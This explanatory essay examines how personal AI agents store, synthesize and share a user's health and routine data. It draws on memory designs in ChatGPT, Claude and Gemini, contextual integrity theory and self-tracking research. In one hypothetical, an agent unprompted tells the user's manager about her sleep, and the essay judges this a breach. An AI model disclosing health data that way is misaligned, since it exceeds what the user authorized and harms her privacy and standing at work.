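# What personal AI agents may remember and share about a user's body and habits

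## What does a personal agent remember about a body and a routine?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user across many tasks, using software tools, the user's apps and a memory of earlier sessions. The simplest chatbot answers one query at a time. *AI Agents and Memory*, a briefing from the US think tank New America, says an agent adds a component that plans the steps toward a goal, outside tools such as a calendar or an inbox, credentials for logging in to them, and a profile of the user that lasts from one session to the next.

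OpenAI launched agents of this sort, which it calls dots, on 29 September 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that OpenAI's plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. The examples in its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, are mostly domestic, such as catching an unexpected rise in the internet bill or watching for apartments within a budget.

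A personal agent works better when it knows something about its user, and much of that knowledge is about the user's body. People plan their days around sleep, pills, allergies and regular runs. More than 300 million people a week also ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A memory entry is any item about the user that an agent keeps after the session in which it came up.

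### One remark and one night of sleep

Ana, an invented user, wears a smart ring to bed and talks to her agent most days. On a Tuesday evening she asks for breakfast ideas and mentions that she takes thyroid medicine. That night the ring records 5 hours and 40 minutes of sleep.

The agent has the remark because she typed it into the chat. The ring's figure goes through the maker's app and then the health store on her phone (Apple Health on an iPhone, Health Connect on Android) before it reaches the agent. ChatGPT can receive data from Oura rings this way. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT gets only what the ring's app passes on, so the hours of sleep may arrive without the maker's own sleep score.

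Next, the software has to pick out the remark as worth keeping and write it down, perhaps as "takes thyroid medicine". Some systems do this during the chat and others afterwards. OpenAI does not create memories "directly" from synced health data, such as the ring's figure, but it can create them from conversations that use the data. If Ana asks on Wednesday why she is so tired and ChatGPT points to her short nights, those nights become part of a conversation, and ChatGPT can then make a memory of them.

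A new entry also has to be consistent with the old ones. OpenAI's example of a conflict, quoted by the technology site Thurrott, is a memory holding both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". An agent can merge or replace single entries, or it can use the more ambitious method of memory synthesis, in which a background process rewrites many past conversations into an updated picture of the user. Synthesis can resolve the contradiction, but it can also drop the wording and the occasion of a remark, so "takes thyroid medicine" might become "manages a thyroid condition", which Ana never said.

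An agent may store its memories on the provider's servers or on the user's own machine. It may keep them as a list of notes, a running summary, text files, database tables, or a vector store, which holds text encoded as numbers that software can search by meaning but a person cannot read.

When Ana comes back on Friday, software looks up entries that seem relevant to her new question and adds them to the model's input, because the language model itself does not retain her remark from Tuesday. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes this step, called retrieval, as selective. The system looks for context when that is likely to improve a response, rather than searching the whole history every time. The last step is use, as when Ana asks for a morning schedule and the answer leaves a gap between the pill and the coffee. ChatGPT may also include remembered details in a web search query, such as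 a dietary preference when the user wants a restaurant.

### Three kinds of entry

By the autumn, Ana's agent holds six entries about her body and routine. They come from different sources. A stated entry records what the user said, a measured entry records what a device measured, and an inferred entry records what the system concluded from either.

| | Memory entry | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
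| (a) | Ana takes thyroid medicine | Stated | She said so in a chat |
| (b) | She sleeps 5 h 50 min a night | Measured | Her ring, over four weeks |
| (c) | Her energy is low on Mondays | Inferred | The agent's conclusion |
| (d) | She may be pregnant | Inferred | The agent's conclusion from skin temperature and resting heart rate |
| (e) | She runs alone by the river at 6:30 | Stated | She mentioned it in passing and the agent noted it |
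| (f) | She asked about chest pain | Stated | A single question in March |

The labels simplify the entries. Entry (f) counts as stated because Ana typed it, but she typed a question, not a statement, and she may have been asking about her father. Entry (b) is an average of a device's estimates. Entry (e) contains no medical facts, but it shows when and where a woman is alone.

*HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far the kinds differ in reliability. It presents a health agent that people can run on their own hardware, and the researchers tested language models in it on public recordings from wearable devices. On questions with numerical answers, such as an average heart rate, the best model, Gemini-3.5-flash, was right 94% of the time. The researchers also had models summarize a participant's fatigue, readiness and stress from the wearable data alone, and a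 judge model scored each summary against what the participant had reported. Gemini-3.5-flash scored 14.6%, and the highest score for any model was 46%.

That is roughly the gap between (b) and (c). Ana's agent has her chats as well as her ring data, so it may do better on her Mondays than these models did on strangers, and a judge model's score is a less precise measure than a check on a number. Still, the gap is wide enough that an agent should not treat the two entries as equally reliable.

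### How ChatGPT's memory changed

ChatGPT has had three memory designs in a little over two years, and users have become less involved in choosing what it remembers. OpenAI's own account, *Dreaming*, starts with the saved memories of April 2024. The model wrote these during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The saved memories also became outdated over time.

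In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past chats as well as its saved notes. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, goes through the chat history and curates memories without being asked. It ran alongside the saved notes until June 2026, when OpenAI launched a much more capable version as the main system. This version combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a statement about a trip the user has already taken. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to extend the system to them.

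Under the 2024 design, Ana would probably have had to say "remember this" for her thyroid remark to be saved, and her question about chest pain would most likely have stayed in the March chat where she asked it. Synthesis can draw on both. An advantage is that if she stops taking the medicine and mentions it, what the agent remembers can change without her having to find an old note. OpenAI reports that, on tests it designed itself, the newest version beats earlier ones at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current.

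The user sees the resulting memory as a summary that she can read and correct. OpenAI acknowledges that this summary may omit details, including some that the company considers unsuitable to include. How far a user can check and delete such a memory is a separate question from how the system builds it.

### Claude, Gemini and memory kept at home

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction with its assistant, Claude. The older version of Claude's memory condensed a user's chats into one summary and updated it every 24 hours. A small number of organizations still have that version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic introduced the newer version in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude now saves individual topics during the chat, each as a short file that the user can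 open and edit.

By default, Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics, ethnicity and similar subjects. A user who is tired of explaining the same allergy can turn on memory for sensitive topics, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves one. Under the default, Ana's medicine, her possible pregnancy and her chest-pain question should all stay out of memory. Claude would probably remember her run by the river, since it does remember "the people and places in your work and life". It might or might not remember her low energy on Mondays.

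Google's Gemini can draw on a wider range of data through a feature called Personal Intelligence. As Google described it in March 2026, the feature personalizes answers using past Gemini chats and whichever Google apps the user connects: Gmail, Calendar and Drive, Photos, YouTube, and the saved data of Search, Maps and Shopping. It was then open only to paying adults in the United States. Users had to opt in to connecting the apps, while the use of past chats was on by default, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Although none of these is a health app, a calendar can hold clinic appointments, an inbox pharmacy receipts, and a search history symptoms, so Gemini may obtain information about Ana's thyroid even if she never mentions it in a chat.

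Other agents keep their memory on the user's own machine. OpenClaw, an assistant that people host themselves and reach through messaging apps, popularized this approach, and HiMe applies it to wearables. The watch sends readings in batches through the phone to the user's own server, where software converts them to a common format, removes duplicates and stores them in a single database. A statistical check that takes little compute monitors the incoming data and runs the language model only when something looks unusual. HiMe stores the agent's conclusions about the person in Markdown, a plain-text format that Liu and colleagues chose over a vector store. Ana could open the file and delete the line containing "may be pregnant".

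Even with local storage, some of Ana's data can leave her hardware. HiMe also works with 15 outside model providers, and if she picks one, the text the model needs for an answer is sent to that provider. Liu and colleagues recommend running an open model locally for that reason. The smallest model they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed at every role and invented numbers in 47% of the analysis tasks, so the private option needs a reasonably strong computer.

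### Skills and connectors

Personal agents gain abilities and data through two kinds of add-on. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability. One of Anthropic's examples is a template for reviewing requests to a health insurer for advance approval of treatment. A connector lets the agent read data from another service, such as a wearable's app or a medical record. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that New America compares to a USB-C plug because one design fits many services. Someone other than the agent's maker may have written either kind of add-on, which raises security questions.

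### The health products of early 2026

Between January and March 2026, five companies launched products that connect medical records and body data to an assistant. *The health AI agent rush*, by Christakis, compares them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. Amazon opened Health AI to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, on 22 January and more widely in March. Microsoft launched Copilot Health on 12 March, and Perplexity launched Perplexity Health a week later.

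The five companies handled health data in very similar ways. Each got medical records through an intermediary, such as the companies b.well and HealthEx or a state's health information exchange, and took in data from wearables and wellness apps. All five promised not to train their models on health data and to store health conversations separately from ordinary chat. Christakis, a law scholar at Grenoble, considers these meaningful steps but finds the training promise narrower than it sounds. It may still allow product analytics, and Amazon describes training on "abstracted patterns" stripped of direct identifiers. Only Perplexity partly disclosed how long it keeps uploaded health data. None of the five is subject to the main US health privacy law.

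OpenAI made the strongest promise about memory. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space with its own memories. Context from ordinary chats could enter that space, but health information and memories would "never flow back into your non-Health chats". Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* reported at the time that Anthropic kept health conversations out of Claude's chat memory.

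Both companies have since changed their positions. Anthropic's users can now opt in to having health remembered. OpenAI gave up the separate space on 23 July, when it relaunched the product as Health in ChatGPT, open to US users, with connected data available in any conversation. The reason it gave was fair: more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. But the change means that a memory from a conversation about Ana's sleep can now surface when she is planning a holiday. The old one-way wall remains only in the projects that hold early users' previous health chats, though users can also set up a project with its own closed memory.

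The default permission also loosened. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected health data unless the user had chosen to always allow it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for add-ons, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. OpenAI lists this option one step above "Allow read actions", so it presumably lets ChatGPT read her sleep record without asking.

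The training promise changed last. At the start of November, OpenAI excluded both the connected data and every conversation that used it from model training, whatever the user's settings. By the end of the month, the exclusion covered only the synced data. A general setting called "Improve the model for everyone" now determines whether OpenAI may train on conversations that refer to the data and on content derived from it. OpenAI narrowed its advertising promise in the same way, and it now mentions only the synced data. Ana's ring readings are therefore still excluded from training, but OpenAI may train on a chat in which ChatGPT explains them to her. Health is also rolling out in dots, so the agent that watches her internet bill will also be able to read her sleep data if she connects it.

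## When is it appropriate for health information to pass from one party to another?

An agent that can read Ana's sleep record may also write to her manager, book her appointments and order her groceries. Most people in her position would be happy for their doctor to see that record, but not their manager. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, bases her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on this difference. Under this theory, people and companies respect privacy as long as they follow the norms of the information's social context when they pass it on.

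### The five parameters

The theory began as an account of privacy in public places. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that store loyalty cards and closed-circuit cameras can violate a right to privacy even though they mostly record things a bystander could see, because every setting has norms about what others may learn there and how far they may spread it. Equating privacy with secrecy would give little reason to object to such surveillance. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives friendship as an example. A friend may hear about someone's politics, feelings and perhaps sexual history, but may not repeat them to a third person.

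Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) made the idea more exact. Extracts published by the US research network Internet2 describe a context as a structured social setting, such as health care, with its own activities, roles, norms and purposes. A norm about information has five parameters: the subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes).

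Nissenbaum (2019) acknowledges in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that many readers find the transmission principle puzzling. Consent is the best-known example. Others are confidentiality, legal compulsion, need, sale, and reciprocity, in which information passes both ways. Friends usually confide in each other, whereas a patient learns little about the doctor's health. Roles matter too, because a doctor, unlike an unspecified "Person A", has training and obligations. A description that leaves out any of the five parameters is ambiguous, and in surveys that Nissenbaum ran with Kirsten Martin, people interpreted incomplete descriptions in different ways.

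Software can check norms of this form. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth et al., 2006) expresses them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In this model, a message is acceptable if it satisfies at least one norm that permits it and every norm that restricts it. For example, Nissenbaum cites a US health rule that a clinic may show patients their psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's prior approval. A program could verify that the clinic followed this rule by looking for an approval dated earlier than the disclosure, but it could not determine whether the rule is a good one.

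### Judging a new practice

To test a new practice, an analyst describes it with the five parameters and compares it with the established norm for that context. If a parameter has changed in a way the norm does not allow, the practice is a prima facie violation, which means it is suspect until someone justifies it. According to Internet2's extracts from the book, this test alone would rule out many useful inventions, so the analyst also asks whether the new practice is morally better than the old one.

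That evaluation has three layers. The analyst considers who gains and who loses, then ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context itself, which is the most distinctive layer. If only competing interests counted, patients might lose to employers who want healthy recruits and marketers who want customers for a new drug. But as Nissenbaum points out, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, and then health care fails at its purpose. The same reasoning can support sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, because reporting protects health.

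Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes they represent a settled compromise among many interests. She admits that critics may call this naive, since customs often survive because they suit the powerful.

### Ana's sleep record in four places

Entry (b), the 5 hours and 50 minutes a night that Ana's ring measured over four weeks, could pass to her doctor, her employer, a meal-planning skill or the agent's own later sessions.

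| Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, as a patient | Her agent, at her request | Her doctor | Four weeks of sleep measurements | In confidence, for treatment | Appropriate |
| Ana, as an employee | Her agent, unprompted | Her manager | Four weeks of sleep measurements | None that Ana agreed to | Breach |
| Ana, as a customer | Her agent, when the skill requests data | The skill's developer | Four weeks of sleep measurements | The developer's terms of use | No settled norm; probably inappropriate |
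| Ana, as a user | Her agent, from memory | The same agent in a new session | Four weeks of sleep measurements | Kept for general helpfulness | Depends on the task |

Ana has a doctor's appointment about her tiredness and tells the agent to send her sleep record ahead. Patients have always described their sleep to doctors. The agent now sends the information, and a measured average replaces "I sleep badly", but Ana chose to share it and the doctor must keep it confidential. Sharing the same information could be inappropriate under a different transmission principle. If the clinic received her readings every night indefinitely, Ana could no longer decide what to bring up. Tian Wang of the University of Illinois argued at a June 2026 symposium on the theory that existing norms often fail to address monitoring on that scale (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026, *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*).

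The employer learns of the record by accident. Ana asks the agent to move a Monday meeting, and the agent explains to her manager that she has been sleeping under six hours a night. The message is a breach because the information now reaches someone who decides on her promotion. A different transmission principle could make the disclosure appropriate, since nobody would object if Ana chose to tell her manager herself. If she drove a night bus, safety rules might require her to report that she was too tired to work. Those rules would justify passing on that one fact, but hardly four weeks of measurements.

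At the same symposium, Hassan and Bashir presented a study of connected heart monitors. Participants' judgments depended particularly on who received the information, and they distinguished among clinicians, relatives, manufacturers and insurers.

No established norm covers the meal-planning skill. The nearest comparisons are a dietitian, who may well ask about sleep and keeps the answer confidential, and a grocery store, which has no reason to ask. A developer who offers only ordinary terms of use is closer to the store. Sharing the information would be easier to defend if the developer were a dietitian with a duty of confidentiality. It would also be acceptable if the agent changed the type of information and sent only "wants breakfasts that take five minutes".

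In later sessions, whether it is appropriate for the agent to use the record can depend on the user's task, which is not one of the five parameters. The record is useful on Friday, when Ana asks whether she should attempt a hard workout. On Saturday, she asks for help with a job application, and the agent retrieves the record again. This is inappropriate, even though the subject, sender, recipient and information type are the same and only the task has changed.

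### Is storage a flow?

Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another. On a strict reading, an entry that stays with the same agent does not flow, so the theory does not cover how long the agent may keep it.

The gap is smaller when a company runs the agent than when the agent runs on Ana's own hardware. The company is a party that received the record when Ana connected her ring, while saving a file on her own hardware adds no new party. Nissenbaum still thinks recording matters. She argues that ten people who glimpse a shopper's cart on ten occasions are not equivalent, for privacy, to one party that records and stores its contents. An agent that keeps a lasting memory of Ana's sleep, medicine and running route resembles that single recorder.

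The computer scientist Anupam Datta has proposed adding use as another parameter. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was "increasingly persuaded", because a company can get another company's data by buying that company, even where rules forbid a direct transfer. The problem can also arise without a takeover. When OpenAI changed its training promise in November, it held the same chats as before, and only their permitted use changed.

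One could also include the purpose in the transmission principle, as *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) does with the example "for a medical check up." Either solution would work for Ana, as long as the agent stores the purpose with the entry. Otherwise, software has no basis for treating Saturday's job application differently from Friday's workout.

### Who receives the information when one agent serves every context?

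Nissenbaum's argument in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015) predates personal agents, but it counts against treating a product such as ChatGPT as a context with its own norms. In 2012 the White House had proposed that companies use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provided it. Nissenbaum found four meanings of "context" in the debate that followed: a technology platform, an industry, a business model and a social domain. If a business model defines the context, a company's own practices determine what its customers may expect. She concluded that the proposal would change something only if "context" meant a social domain.

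On that view, Ana's sleep record belongs to health care whether she discusses it in a health app or while planning a holiday. OpenAI's early users had most of their health conversations outside its dedicated health space, as we would expect if people don't organize their lives by product. The old barrier around that space was still somewhat useful, but it followed the boundary of a product, which only roughly matched that of a social domain.

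It is therefore incomplete to say that "the agent" receives information. A full description would also name the company that runs the agent, the role the agent is acting in at that moment, and whoever will see its output. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, participants in the symposium's opening panel, which included Nissenbaum, worried that the word "agent" can obscure who is acting and whose interests the system serves, and that it may lead users to overestimate their own control. When Ana's manager reads about her sleep, it is unclear whether Ana, the model or the company counts as the sender, and therefore who should be held responsible for the disclosure.

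### Inferences and raw signals

An inference can change the type of information a company holds, even when the company collects no new data. Nissenbaum's example is the retailer Target, which used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. She rejects the common assumption among companies that if they hold data legitimately, they may draw conclusions from it and handle those conclusions under the same rules. People expect medical confidentiality to govern news of heart disease, even when a fitness platform can predict the disease from weight and exercise habits it properly received.

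Entry (d) has the same structure. Ana allowed her agent to read her skin temperature and resting heart rate. A possible pregnancy is a different type of information, so her permission for the readings does not determine who may learn of it. Nissenbaum adds that a revealing conclusion can justify stricter rules for the data it was drawn from. For example, the United States restricted the use of Social Security numbers after their role in identity fraud became clear.

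Nissenbaum recognizes that raw signals are harder for the theory to handle. She calls them data primitives. A mouse click or a pair of coordinates means nothing to most people until someone interprets it, so no norm applies to it. Ana has to decide about her ring's signals when she connects it, but what they mean may become clear only weeks later.

Work that Shore Ingber and Andalibi presented at the symposium suggests that time matters too. They asked 598 people about AI-generated conclusions and predictions. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on outputs about the present or near future than about the distant future, particularly when the outputs concerned identity or major life events. None of the five parameters covers that distinction.

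### When there is no norm, or people disagree

The theory of contextual integrity allows for missing norms. According to Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a flow of information can conform to the existing norms, breach one, or be covered by none. The last two cases call for the fuller evaluation of interests, values and purposes. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that the analyst need not find an older practice for comparison, because many new flows have no reasonable precursor.

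This leaves much to judgment, which is where critics have focused. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis considers what would happen if courts adopted the theory. Scholars once compared search engines with public libraries, which made strict confidentiality look like the relevant norm. A company's lawyers would look for a comparison that suited the company better. Ana's agent could be compared to a diary, a secretary, a nurse or a shop assistant, and each comparison brings different norms. Companies have more money and go to court repeatedly, so Diamantis expects them to win more of these arguments and gradually narrow the scope of privacy. His prediction is about courts, and he does not claim that any rival theory would do better. But a company faces the same choice of comparison when it decides on an agent's default settings, and nobody in that discussion has to argue for the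 user.

Diamantis also collects earlier objections. James Rule doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts, though the same doubt applies to most ethical theories that leave room for judgment. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte object more specifically that an analysis based on prevailing norms can miss the needs of vulnerable people. In many families, for example, it is normal for a woman to tell her partner early that she may be pregnant. An agent that treated this as a rule could endanger a woman who is afraid of her partner. Nissenbaum answers such worries by saying that the evaluation step can expose "the tyranny of convention", but it can do so only if whoever carries it out considers people in that woman's position.

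Apparent agreement may also be misleading. Chanenson and Chetty interviewed 19 high school students and found most of them comfortable with how schools' software handled academic data. But much of that software is compulsory, so their comfort may partly be resignation. Discussing such cases, participants at the symposium noted that while people are still negotiating a norm, it is difficult to say whether the theory describes the norm or prescribes it. The same difficulty applies to personal agents, because people are still negotiating the norms for them.

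A company can also influence what people expect. Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University called this "context gaming" at the symposium and gave manipulative interface design as one method. He recommends combining contextual integrity with data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Companies can also abuse that principle by stating the purpose very broadly. A meal planner that promises "whole-body nutrition" could claim to need Ana's sleep record, but the norms of grocery shopping would give her a reason to refuse. If users had grown used to handing over such records, a strict test of necessity might still protect her.

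### How does this differ from consent and from lists of sensitive data?

Most websites and apps rely on notice and consent, in which the company describes its practices and the user accepts them or leaves. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix this model, because it assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. If Ana connected her ring in early November, she could not have known that OpenAI would narrow its promise about training by the end of the month.

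Contextual integrity treats consent as one transmission principle among many. It is often the decisive one, as it was when Ana sent her record to the doctor. Her consent can also permit flows that depart from custom, such as publishing her sleep data for anyone to read. But clicking "allow" once does not make every later flow appropriate.

A fixed list of sensitive subjects works differently because it is based only on the type of information. Claude's default exclusion of health and similar subjects from memory is one example. An agent following such a list would not keep the entry about Ana's thyroid medicine, even if she later asked whether a supplement was safe to take with it. But it could keep the entry about her solitary morning run, which may be the most dangerous of the six if the wrong person sees it.

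When an agent saves an entry, it knows the information type but usually cannot tell who will eventually receive the information or under what condition, which are two of the five parameters in Nissenbaum's theory. A list needs only the information type, so it is a reasonable, if crude, guide to what an agent should save by default. Contextual integrity is a much better guide to what the agent should disclose. Nissenbaum accepts simple categories in carefully defined settings, such as a hospital system that gives fewer people access to records of mental disorders than to most other records.

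### Have AI researchers applied the theory properly?

Researchers have used contextual integrity to build privacy tests and safeguards for language models. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu judged nine such projects against four tenets: privacy is appropriate flow, appropriate flows follow norms, all five parameters define a flow, and someone must assess whether the norms are legitimate. Seven projects specified the five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others mostly tried to prevent leaks of sensitive data, minimize data or check legal compliance. None met the tenet on norms or the one on legitimacy.

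Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that many of the projects used laws or survey answers in place of norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Surveys collect preferences, and people may dislike the rule that doctors report certain diseases even though it serves public health. The two researchers also found that none of the nine projects controlled for both the wording of questions and the order of options, either of which can change a language model's answers.

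In the researchers' defense, Nissenbaum had already written that a reader may accept some of her theses without the rest, and three of the teams deliberately left the legitimacy of norms outside their scope. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say the earlier work is not obsolete. They want the researchers to claim less, for instance that a system checks legal compliance and is inspired by the theory.

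That request is fair, but their own route to better norms is slow because it involves deliberation among academics, officials and industry. Anyone testing an agent this year needs an answer key before then, so surveys and statutes will probably remain the usual substitutes. That choice affects what the results mean. For example, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had eight annotators rate which flows were appropriate, so a high score on their test shows that a system agrees with those eight people.

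## What has self-tracking research found about body data?

People recorded their habits long before software did it for them. Benjamin Franklin tracked his progress on 13 virtues for 60 years, and the designer Buckminster Fuller documented his life every 15 minutes in a scrapbook. Researchers have since studied why people start tracking themselves with phones and wristbands, what they think the data reveals and who else gets to see it. Their surveys help predict what Ana would expect of her agent. Engineers and medical researchers have tested what a computer can infer from the devices' signals, which affects how much weight the agent's inferred entries deserve.

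### The quantified self

The quantified self movement began around 2007 and promised "self-knowledge through self-tracking". In Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026), David Shaywitz writes that the first wave largely fizzled because people had plenty of data but little insight. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, tracked his activity, work and sleep for years and concluded in 2016 that he had gained "no non-obvious lessons or incentives" from it.

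Li, Dey and Forlizzi (2010), in *A Stage-Based Model of Personal Informatics Systems*, identified where self-trackers run into problems. They surveyed 68 people who recorded and reviewed information about themselves, interviewed 11 of them, and divided self-tracking into five stages. In the preparation stage, people decide what to record and with which tool. In collection, they record it. In integration, they get the data into a usable form, for instance by typing handwritten notes into a spreadsheet. In reflection, they look for patterns, and in action, they change something. Problems in one stage carry over to the next. For example, one participant wanted to understand his sleep but recorded it too irregularly to see a trend.

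Ana's ring collects her data, the health store on her phone integrates it, and her agent's language model does much of the reflecting for her. Li and colleagues expected automation to relieve users of work, but they also warned of inaccurate analysis and a loss of control. If the ring records time lying awake as sleep, the error carries into the four-week average, the agent's conclusions and its advice, and Ana sees only the advice. One survey participant used a finance website that automatically sorted transactions and got about 95% of them right, but needed it to be "almost perfect" before using it for more than curiosity.

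Li and colleagues recruited self-tracking enthusiasts, largely through blogs and forums on the subject. Even in this group, only 12 of the 68 participants recorded their sleeping habits and only 7 their medication, and they had to do so by hand. A ring now records sleep automatically, and one remark in a chat can be enough to record a medicine.

### Tracking without a goal

The five stages best describe someone who wants to change a habit. Epstein, Ping and colleagues (2015) found in *A Lived Informatics Model of Personal Informatics* that many people track themselves for other reasons. They surveyed 105 people who tracked physical activity, 99 who tracked their finances and 83 who tracked their location, and interviewed 22 trackers. Some were curious, while others wanted a record, a reward or a way to let friends know where they were. "Lived informatics" is the name for this view of tracking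 as part of everyday life.

Epstein and colleagues' model also includes stopping and restarting. People forget to track, tire of the upkeep, skip entries on purpose or suspend tracking for a while. Gina Neff, a sociologist who wrote the book *Self-Tracking* with the anthropologist Dawn Nafus, said in *Exploring the world of self-tracking* (Neff and Sutcliffe, 2017) that people stop using most wearables and apps within about six months.

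Lapses in tracking can leave an agent with outdated memories. If Ana puts her ring in a drawer in October, the agent may still hold "sleeps 5 h 50 min a night" in March, when it could be badly wrong. Ana may also miss a single night, either because she forgot to charge the ring or because she did not want that night recorded. An agent that fills the gap with an average, or treats it as a sign of something, ignores the possibility that she chose not to record it. Epstein and colleagues asked whether a food journal should show people their old eating habits when they return to it, and left this as an open design problem. An agent has to answer a similar question whenever it retrieves an old entry.

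Neff and Nafus emphasize that people make sense of their numbers together. At quantified-self meetings, Neff saw people trying to find out whether their numbers were normal and how to design a trial on themselves. Someone who asks an agent instead gets a quicker answer but may never hear from another person with numbers like hers. Neff was skeptical that more data would improve health care. A typical comment from doctors in their research was "I don't need more data; I need more resources."

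She criticized companies for acting as if they alone owned data that customers thought of as theirs. The anthropologist Bill Maurer has suggested replacing ownership with "kinship", in which the company and the customer both have rights and responsibilities toward data they produced together. This idea fits an inferred entry fairly well. The agent inferred "may be pregnant" from temperatures Ana supplied, so she and the company produced the entry together, although it describes only her.

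### How routine data travels

In *The diverse domains of quantified selves*, Lupton sorts self-tracking into five modes. In the private mode, people track for their own purposes, and in the communal mode, they share the results with other trackers. In the pushed mode, someone else, such as a doctor or an insurer offering a discount, encourages them to track, and in the imposed mode, they can hardly refuse. In the exploited mode, other parties use the data for their own benefit. Lupton is concerned about function creep, the gradual spread of data to purposes people did not have in mind when they began tracking.

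Fitness tracking promoted by an employer can involve that employer in a worker's medical history. *Understanding fitness tracker users' security and privacy knowledge, attitudes and behaviours* (Gabriele and Chiasson, 2020) recounts a news report about a man who had had a heart attack and whose employer ran a wellness program. The employer monitored his fitness data, and someone there commented on how much more active he had become. He reportedly did not find this intrusive, but the comment was a compliment. A colleague whose activity was falling would have had more to lose from the same monitoring and could not have counted on an equally good experience.

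In 2018, a public heat map from Strava, an app for recording runs and rides, revealed the locations and habits of troops at secret bases. The map combined users' anonymous activity from around the world. In Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria, few other people used the app, so the bright lines showed where soldiers exercised. Removing names did not prevent this because the combined pattern of activity was itself sensitive, even though the soldiers probably saw no reason to hide any single run.

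Ana's entry (e) contains more than the heat map did, since it attaches a name, a time and the word "alone" to a route. Such data matters for civilians too. Zufferey, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2023) mention in *“Revoked just now!” Users’ Behaviors toward Fitness-Data Sharing with Third-Party Applications* that thieves can use the speeds cyclists post online to find expensive bikes.

### What do people think their data reveals?

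For *Are Those Steps Worth Your Privacy?* (2021), Velykoivanenko, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues gave Fitbit wristbands to 227 university students for four months, then surveyed them all and interviewed 19. A large majority thought that someone could use the data to infer their age, sexual activity, menstrual cycle and drug use with at least moderate precision. Almost all thought that no one could infer their religion, political views or sexual orientation. One student reasoned that physiological data reveals physiological facts.

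That rule of thumb is sensible but incomplete. Velykoivanenko and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used wrist movements to work out what people were typing or the code of a mechanical padlock. Some students also confused what the company can infer with what users tell it, and thought it could know certain facts because users can enter them in the app. Ana could make the opposite mistake and assume that her agent cannot know about a pregnancy she has never mentioned.

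The students' worries did not match what they thought could be inferred. About 62% were at least moderately worried that someone might accurately infer their personality, 61% their socioeconomic status and 57% their political views. Fewer (51%) were as worried about sexual activity, although they considered it much easier to infer than political views. Their most common fears were manipulation by targeted advertising and rejection by family or friends. Many were not worried about religion or sexual orientation because they lived in a "safe country", and a Muslim student said he would be very concerned elsewhere. An inference that is harmless for one user can therefore be dangerous for another, so a single worldwide list of sensitive facts is hard to defend.

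People also distinguish between possible and likely uses of their data. Gabriele and Chiasson presented 212 tracker users in several countries with 20 scenarios, including one in which an employer rejects job applicants because their sleep data suggests poor mental health. According to Velykoivanenko and colleagues' summary, 61% thought this possible and only 21% thought it likely. The gap helps explain why people take few precautions, but it doesn't prove they are naive, since something can be feasible and rare.

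Interviews about health care had similar findings. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), a study of systems that monitor patients through sensors, one interviewee said that people see almost no risk in accelerometer data, although studies have identified individuals from it. A caregiver worried that companies might one day use such data to "flag or discriminate against your child", especially at work. Another interviewee compared the technology to genetic tests for Huntington's disease, which can reveal the illness long before symptoms appear.

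Few of the students understood where their data went. Velykoivanenko and colleagues asked them to draw its path from the wristband to the company and back, and 21% did so correctly. The most common mistake was to leave out the phone and connect the wristband directly to Fitbit's servers. Only 11% included privacy concerns, such as a business partner or an intelligence agency receiving the data. Over the four months, 22% changed a privacy setting and 13 people took the wristband off during the day for privacy. An agent adds a model provider, a memory and perhaps several skills to this path, so we should not expect its users to draw it more accurately.

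### Whom would they let see it?

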